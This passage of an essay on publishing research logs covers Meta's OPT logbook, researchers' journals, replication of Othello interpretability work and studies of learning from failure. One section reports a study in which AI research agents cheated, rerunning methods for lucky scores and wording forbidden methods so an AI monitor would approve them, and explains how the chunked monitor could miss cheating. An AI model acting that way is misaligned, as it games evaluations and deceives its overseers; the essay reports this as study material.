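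A short calculation shows how much time all this cost. The run needed about 4.3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and each of its 992 processors could do up to 1.47 × 10¹⁴ a second, so

4.3 × 10²³ ÷ (992 × 1.47 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.9 million seconds,

or about 34 days. The run took between 56 and 63 days, depending on the source, so the processors were doing useful work for only a little over half the time. A reader who saw only the finished model would have no way of knowing this.

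The paper covers these troubles in a few paragraphs and refers readers to the logbook for the details of one change. An engineer who restarts a run and writes down the new settings doesn't yet know whether the error will climb again, so such an entry is as contemporaneous as Kwa's plans, and there must have been many of them. However, Meta published the logbook about four months after training ended, when it already knew that the model worked. Readers have to trust that nobody tidied it, and they can't tell whether Meta would have released the record of a failed run. Meta later released logbooks for the smaller models in the series. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta open sources OPT-66B* (2022) called this the first time anyone in the industry had released such extensive notes with a set of models and their paper.

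Few people will read a 114-page logbook of restarts. *OPT-175B* points out that the run's start and end dates are 63 days apart, although Zhang elsewhere gave its length as 56 days, but it doesn't search the logbook for the missing week. In *OPT-175B large language model applications*, Meta AI hoped that the notes would help newcomers. They are probably most useful to someone whose own run has just failed and who wants to look up that problem.

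### When the researcher is an AI agent

People find it tedious to keep a log, but an AI agent produces one automatically because it works by writing out its reasoning and commands. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) described an Anthropic project that produced a large volume of such logs. Teams of agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in total.

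To get a score, the agent had to write a "mini-paper" before training, describing its method and the reasons for it. The system then froze the text so that the agent couldn't rewrite its reasons to fit the result, and published it to the other agents when the result came in. A separate AI monitor compared the mini-paper with the code and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. This is stricter than anything in the human projects described so far, since Turner could forget to write down a prediction.

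The mini-papers are still weak as forecasts. In one that Chen and colleagues print, the agent expects its training to "transfer" to new questions but gives no probability or expected effect size, so almost any improvement would fit. Adding a line with a predicted score would be easy, and after 1,601 methods the researchers could measure precisely how well calibrated the agents were.

Reporting the total number of attempts also helps readers judge the best methods. For each kind of behaviour, the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the top one would score about 5 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias, plot every method's score in order, and test the leading methods on a benchmark the agents never saw.

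The transcripts show things that the mini-papers leave out. Chen and colleagues had AI monitors search them and found 39 attempts at cheating, or 2.4% of the total. In most of these, the agent reran the same method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent planned how to describe a forbidden method so that it would look innocent and the monitor would approve it. No reader could detect this from the description.

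Even a complete transcript may not contain an agent's real reasons. Tan argued in January 2025 that a model could write out its reasoning with perfect honesty and still leave a lot unsaid, as people do when they assume a listener can fill in the gaps. A model that knows much more than its readers could leave gaps they can't fill. Holmes had a similar problem with Krebs's notebooks.

The transcripts were also too long for the monitors to read at once. The first monitor split each transcript into chunks, gave every chunk a suspicion score from 1 to 5, and flagged the whole transcript if any chunk scored 4 or more. Claude Opus 4.8 then read the flagged transcripts in full. The 2.4% figure therefore depends on how well one set of AI systems can spot cheating by another, and it excludes any cheating that the first monitor didn't flag.

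Outsiders could check that figure with the transcripts, but the report doesn't mention releasing them. The report is a detailed summary that includes one agent's mini-paper in full, another in abridged form, and a few quotations from transcripts. It also links to a repository labelled "Code and benchmarks". Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* is a shorter summary of the same work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the company's earlier study of research agents by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also came with a link to its code. Other people can use the code to run a similar experiment, but their agents will make different choices, so rerunning it can't show what the original agents were thinking when they cheated.

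### Reasons to keep the record private

The most obvious reason for withholding is the commercial one Tan suspects. In his May 2026 note, he cites a possible example, an Anthropic post on how the company shapes Claude's motivations, which he found very thin on detail.

The August report partly supports this and partly answers it. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Using about 2,400 training examples built from simple templates and public datasets, Sonnet raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. Chen and colleagues could describe Sonnet's cheaper method and report the released version's score without explaining how Anthropic trained that version. So a company can publish useful alignment research without revealing its main training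 methods, but in this case the better method stayed private.

In November 2025 Tan wrote that people outside the laboratories can influence them by showing that a problem matters or is easier to solve than the laboratories thought. The laboratories' secrecy means that outsiders will waste some of that effort if a laboratory has already settled the question. A company could reduce the waste by publishing its negative results, which usually reveal less than a working method does, although they would save competitors some time too.

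Some people who worry about superintelligence favor secrecy for a different reason. They argue that almost any insight into how AI works can also help somebody build a more powerful system. The people building such systems far outnumber those trying to make them safe, and they have more money. Safety research also has more steps that researchers must do in sequence, so it loses more when everything speeds up. On this view, publishing an idea rarely helps safety more than it helps the people building dangerous systems, so alignment researchers should share their ideas privately with people they trust, even though this will slow them down.

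The question is a good one, but "nearly always" needs evidence, and the answer surely depends on the idea. The argument for secrecy applies fully to Meta's logbook, which is a practical guide to keeping a very large training run going. It applies much less to DeepMind's finding that a popular interpretability method performed worse than a simple probe, which mostly helps safety researchers choose better projects. Secrecy within a laboratory also does little to keep ideas from people who build powerful AI, since they work for the same company. Researchers who shared work only in small private circles would lose the feedback that OpenAI gives as its reason for publishing early. Supporters of secrecy concede that safety researchers have no established way to share work privately, and some advise people simply to keep their ideas to themselves.

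A laboratory that has to keep a record private could still prove when it was written by publishing a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. If the laboratory later released the file, anybody could recompute the hash and confirm that the text was the same. The private log would then have a more reliable date than Kwa's public one, though readers still couldn't tell how many other files the laboratory had hashed and never released.

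## What readers learn from research logs

Kwa hoped that readers of his journal would give him feedback, avoid his mistakes, or compare their own way of working with his. Readers of a research log might learn a result, a mistake to avoid, more about how research normally goes, or better judgement about which ideas are promising. It is easy to find people who took a result from another researcher's posts, but much harder to find people who took anything else from them. The best evidence about the other kinds of learning comes from schoolchildren and people answering quizzes.

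### Votes and comments

Karma and comments are the easiest signs of reader response to count. By February 2026, the seven posts in Tekofsky's series had a total of 174 karma and 21 comments.

| Post | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Research Principles for 6 Months of AI Alignment Studies | 23 | 3 |
| Three Alignment Schemas & Their Problems | 19 | 1 |
| Loose Threads on Intelligence | 11 | 3 |
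| Optimizing Human Collective Intelligence to Align AI | 13 | 5 |
| Reflections on Deception & Generality in Scalable Oversight (Another OpenAI Alignment Review) | 53 | 7 |
| A Simple Alignment Typology | 34 | 2 |
| Short Notes on Research Process | 21 | 0 |

The review of OpenAI's alignment work got the most karma and a third of all the comments. The short notes on process got the median karma but no comments. Presumably more people are interested in OpenAI than in how one newcomer organises her studies, and a review of a company's plans gives readers something to dispute.

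Votes are poor evidence of learning. People usually vote soon after reading, before they have had a chance to use what they read. Kwa noted that a post had 24 karma on LessWrong but 154 on the Effective Altruism Forum, which has many of the same readers, despite similar exposure on each. The post's content was the same on both sites, so the sixfold gap must have come mostly from the audience. Readers may also learn from a log without voting on it. For example, someone might check their own network a week earlier because of Kwa's KataGo entry but never vote on the entry.

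Comments are a little better, because people can mention what they did or offer to help, as happened under Boris's post. But the only question in Kwa's journal comes from a collaborator, and Kwa heard on a chat server about the paper that changed his plans. He got at least some of the feedback he wanted without the journal.

### Who used what from the Othello project

Other researchers have often used Nanda's results. Lin's group looked for more neurons like the one Nanda had found, and Baldwin (2024) discussed Nanda's work in a student project at the University of Chicago. Alfred Wong's project is more informative because he describes how he worked as well as what he borrowed.

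Wong (2025) began by repeating Nanda's analysis on a smaller, 6×6 board, so that experiments needed less compute. He trained a network on 2 million random games until its top choice was illegal only 0.03% of the time. Linear probes for "mine" and "theirs" worked again. He also found a neuron that responds when F2 is empty, F3 is "theirs" and F4 is "mine", the same kind of pattern that Nanda found on a diagonal. Wong says he took nearly all of the replicated work from Nanda's post on the results.

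Next, Wong wanted to find out how the network computes the board state. His first theory was that it updates the board one move at a time, layer by layer. That would take 31 layers, but the network seemed to use about five. A second theory led him to train a lot of probes that he didn't find very useful. By then he was bogged down, so he borrowed a task that Nanda sets for applicants to his MATS group, a small research project done in a limited number of hours. Wong gave himself 16 hours over two days and narrowed the question to how the network computes that a square is empty.

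Wong's work seems to follow directly from Nanda's 20-hour weekend, but he doesn't mention Nanda's account of his process. He credits the results, the application task and Nanda's software library, TransformerLens. He also cites *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, which announces the account as the third part of the series, so he could well have read it. Nothing in his write-up shows that the account changed what he did.

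He seems to have encountered the sprint as an entry requirement. In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, a later call for applicants, Nanda asks for about 12 hours of research, 20 at most, and provides links to successful past write-ups. Applicants have a stronger reason to study those examples closely than people browsing a forum do. The clearest case of researchers copying a format also involved institutions, with DeepMind's interpretability team modelling its progress updates on Anthropic's.

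### Warnings

Wong made a mistake in his sprint much like the one Kwa made with KataGo. To explain one of the network's attention heads, he needed to know how the head used a move's position in the game, and he assumed that the network's original position vectors kept their meaning from layer to layer. When he checked after the sprint, he found that the vector he needed had no discernible meaning by the layer he was studying. He then trained a new probe for position and got much clearer results.

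Both men had relied on something they could have checked with a plot. Kwa's entry about the corner of the Go board had been public for more than a year by then, but it is hard to see that a warning about Go also applies to Othello.

Wong also put off reading the literature until after the sprint. He then found a paper that seemed to make his intuitive search for features systematic, and remarked that reading first "definitely makes more sense". Case had published the "Ugh" about a duplicated idea the previous October, and Boris later reported rediscovering a known result that June. None of the three mentions having read the others.

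Three cases can't show that warnings fail. A reader who heeds a warning avoids the mistake and has nothing to write about, so successes are rarely recorded.

Psychologists have tested whether people learn from failure, though mostly from their own. *Not Learning From Failure* (Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach, 2019) reports five studies in which 1,674 people answered questions with two possible answers and were told whether they had chosen correctly. Because there were only two options, participants could work out the correct answer from either kind of feedback. Yet a later test showed that they had learned less from being told they were wrong than from being told they were right. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach favour the explanation that failure hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention.

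*Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* raises a serious objection to the scoring of the main task. People who have learned nothing may still try to be consistent with their first answer. The scoring counted a consistent answer as correct if the first one had been right and as incorrect if it had been wrong. Suppose a share L of people learn the answer whichever feedback they get, and the rest answer consistently with probability c. Then

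score after success = L + (1 − L) × c

score after failure = L + (1 − L) × (1 − c)

With made-up values of 50% for L and 80% for c, the scores are 90% and 60%, a gap of 30 points between groups that learned the same amount.

*Learning from failure* (2024) covers six preregistered experiments with 1,306 people. The effect recurred in the three that varied the focus of the feedback messages. This makes a fluke unlikely, but it answers the objection only if the scoring changed too. Keith, Horvath and colleagues, in *Failure to Learn From Failure Is Mitigated*, also ran preregistered tests and concluded that the effect can be reduced. They note that research in schools and workplaces suggests the opposite, that people sometimes learn more from failure than from success.

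Someone reading about Kwa's failure is in a better position to learn than the quiz-takers were. If hurt pride is the problem, another person's mistake should be easier to learn from than one's own. The reader also chose to read about the failure, and Fishbach argues in *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice* that people may ignore the lessons of their failures because they never asked for them.

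A second obstacle affects readers as much as authors. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022), in *You Think Failure is Hard?*, argue that the information in a failure is less direct and so harder to extract, though often of high quality. A simple case shows how large the difference can be. If there are k equally likely options and only one works, then trying one of them gives

log₂ k bits of information if it works

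log₂ (k ÷ (k − 1)) bits if it doesn't

With two options, a success and a failure each give 1 bit of information. With ten, a success gives about 3.3 bits and a failure about 0.15. Research usually offers far more than two options, so readers learn little from hearing only that something failed. They can learn much more from an explanation of why it failed. That one training run sent KataGo to the corner matters to almost nobody else, but anyone training a similar mask can learn from why Kwa's measurements missed it.

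The quizzes also asked for quick answers with little at stake and gave participants a clear verdict, whereas Kwa had spent 14 days on his research and had to discover for himself that there was a problem. He had much more reason to pay attention than a quiz-taker, and perhaps more pride to protect. The experiments make it plausible that researchers sometimes avoid paying attention to their own failures, but they can't be used to estimate how much anyone gains from reading about someone else's.

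### What an ordinary week looks like

The machine-learning researcher leogao writes in *leogao's Shortform* that he was surprised by how much cutting-edge research consists of dealing with "annoying and stupid bottlenecks". He used to blame his inexperience and assumed he would eventually fix the petty problems and spend all his time on real research. He now thinks that anyone doing novel work will always spend most of their time on such bottlenecks.

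A newcomer who has read only papers could easily make the same assumption, because papers rarely mention broken tools. Logs correct this well, because a reader doesn't need to understand circuits to see that Kwa couldn't get someone else's benchmark code to work. Nanda, who was far more experienced, lost time to plotting bugs, and Meta's engineers kept having to restart their training run. Three examples from such different settings are decent evidence that these troubles are normal.

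*Even Einstein Struggled* (Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) tested whether reading about scientists' struggles helps students. It studied 402 students in their first two years at four American high schools, though Education Week (2016) reported 472. Over five weeks, the students read stories about Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. One group read about the scientists' intellectual struggles, another about struggles in their personal lives, and a third only about their achievements.

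Students in both struggle groups did better in science afterwards than those who read only about achievements, and low-performing students gained the most. According to Teachers College's *Learning About Struggles of Famous Scientists May Help Students Succeed in Science*, grades in the achievement group fell from the previous grading period. Something ordinary, such as harder material later in the year, could have caused the fall, but it should have affected all three groups, so the difference between the groups is better evidence than the fall.

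The second group's improvement matters most for research logs, because a story about Einstein's personal troubles contains no advice on how to investigate anything. More of the students in the struggle groups also felt connected to the scientists. The stories therefore probably helped by changing how students felt about science, and the study is weak evidence that reading about intellectual struggles teaches people to handle them.

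Teenagers in a science class also differ a lot from people choosing a research project. People who read interpretability logs have usually done well in technical subjects already, and the students who had done well gained less. The students also knew that Einstein eventually succeeded. Readers of Nanda's Othello account likewise know from the start that he succeeded, but Kwa's journal breaks off with most of its projects unfinished. Some readers may find that reassuring, and others may decide that research isn't for them, which could be useful to learn, but the experiment didn't measure it.

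### Judgement about ideas

The most ambitious claim for logs is that they could improve research taste, the ability to pick informative experiments and hypotheses that are likely to be true. The blogger L Rudolf L analyses this skill in *A model of research skill*, an essay based on interviews with good researchers and his own time in MATS. He doesn't discuss research logs as such, but his argument has clear implications for them.

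He starts with the number of things a researcher could try. If a proof takes four steps and someone picks the right move 80% of the time, each attempt has a 41% chance of success (0.8⁴). At 60% per step, the chance is 13%, so a modest advantage in judgement at each step makes the whole attempt about three times as likely to work.

L Rudolf L thinks people develop this judgement by seeing many ideas succeed or fail. Running your own experiments gives the most reliable feedback, but it's slow. Reading papers is faster, but they mostly report ideas that worked. Suppose researchers try 100 ideas of one kind and 40 work, and they try 400 of another kind and 40 work. Someone who reads the resulting papers sees 40 successes of each kind and may think both kinds are equally promising, even though ideas of the first kind are four times as likely to work.

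Readers of papers also fool themselves into thinking they would have guessed the result. His remedy is to read only the motivation and write down what experiment you would run, then read the methods and write down what you expect to happen. A log suits this exercise better than a paper because its entries already end at points where the author didn't know the outcome. A reader could read Kwa's entry of 15 November, write down a probability that his method beats ACDC, and then look up the *InterpBench* ranking.

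The third way is to ask a more experienced researcher. A big experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour. L Rudolf L puts the speed-up at about 7,000 times, which is roughly the 720 hours in a month divided by six minutes per idea. That figure includes nights and weekends and doesn't account for mentors being wrong. Still, his conclusion that mentors matter most where other feedback is slow would hold even if the speed-up were far smaller.

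Nanda makes a similar case in his call for applicants, writing that research taste takes a long time to gain because the feedback is poor, but very little time to use, so a supervisor can use theirs to help a student. This is only partly independent support, because Nanda was one of the three people L Rudolf L formally interviewed. Another was Lauro Langosco, who had trained the maze-solving mouse.

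The argument about what readers need is persuasive, but existing logs supply very little of it. Kwa, Case and Boris mention 18 projects between them. If a third of such projects succeed, a random sample of 18 could easily have a success rate anywhere from about 10% to 55%. These 18 aren't a random sample, and someone choosing between two ideas needs evidence about each kind of idea. A mentor who has supervised dozens of projects has seen far more failures than a newcomer could find on the forums.

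Nobody seems to have tested whether people who read logs get better at judging ideas. A test would be fairly easy to run. One group of new researchers could read a set of logs while another group read the finished papers on the same projects, and both could then forecast the results of experiments that neither had seen. Comparing the groups' Brier scores would show which had learned more.

### How logs can mislead

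A reader who copies the habits behind Nanda's quick progress over a weekend may not share his experience or, as he warned, his luck. Wong's sprint is a useful comparison because he worked on almost the same network, for nearly as long and with Nanda's tools. He called his results at the end of the sprint "fairly lacklustre", and they became convincing only after he went back and checked an assumption.

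General advice can draw on more cases than a research log. Nanda had supervised over 20 papers by the time he wrote *How I Think About My Research Process*. But he had selected the people who worked on them, and in his recent rounds only about eight candidates reach the final stage. These researchers' habits may suit strong, closely supervised researchers better than someone working alone.

Readers may also trust a result too much because its author is frank about mistakes. Wong reports that he multiplied one vector by ten to get the pictures he expected, and thinks this was necessary because of how he had trained the network. Because he mentioned it, readers know where to look for a problem, but his openness doesn't make the adjustment correct. He also admits that he doesn't know why the attention head exists, since by an earlier layer the network has already computed which squares are empty.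 He suggests disabling the head to see what changes. A result that supported his explanation would be a much better reason to believe it than his candour.

Logs also take time to read. Kwa's journal is under 2,000 words and takes about ten minutes, so it is worth the time if it has even a 2% chance of saving an eight-hour day of work. Meta's 114-page logbook would take roughly three hours at 300 words a page, so its chance of saving a day would have to be more than one in three.
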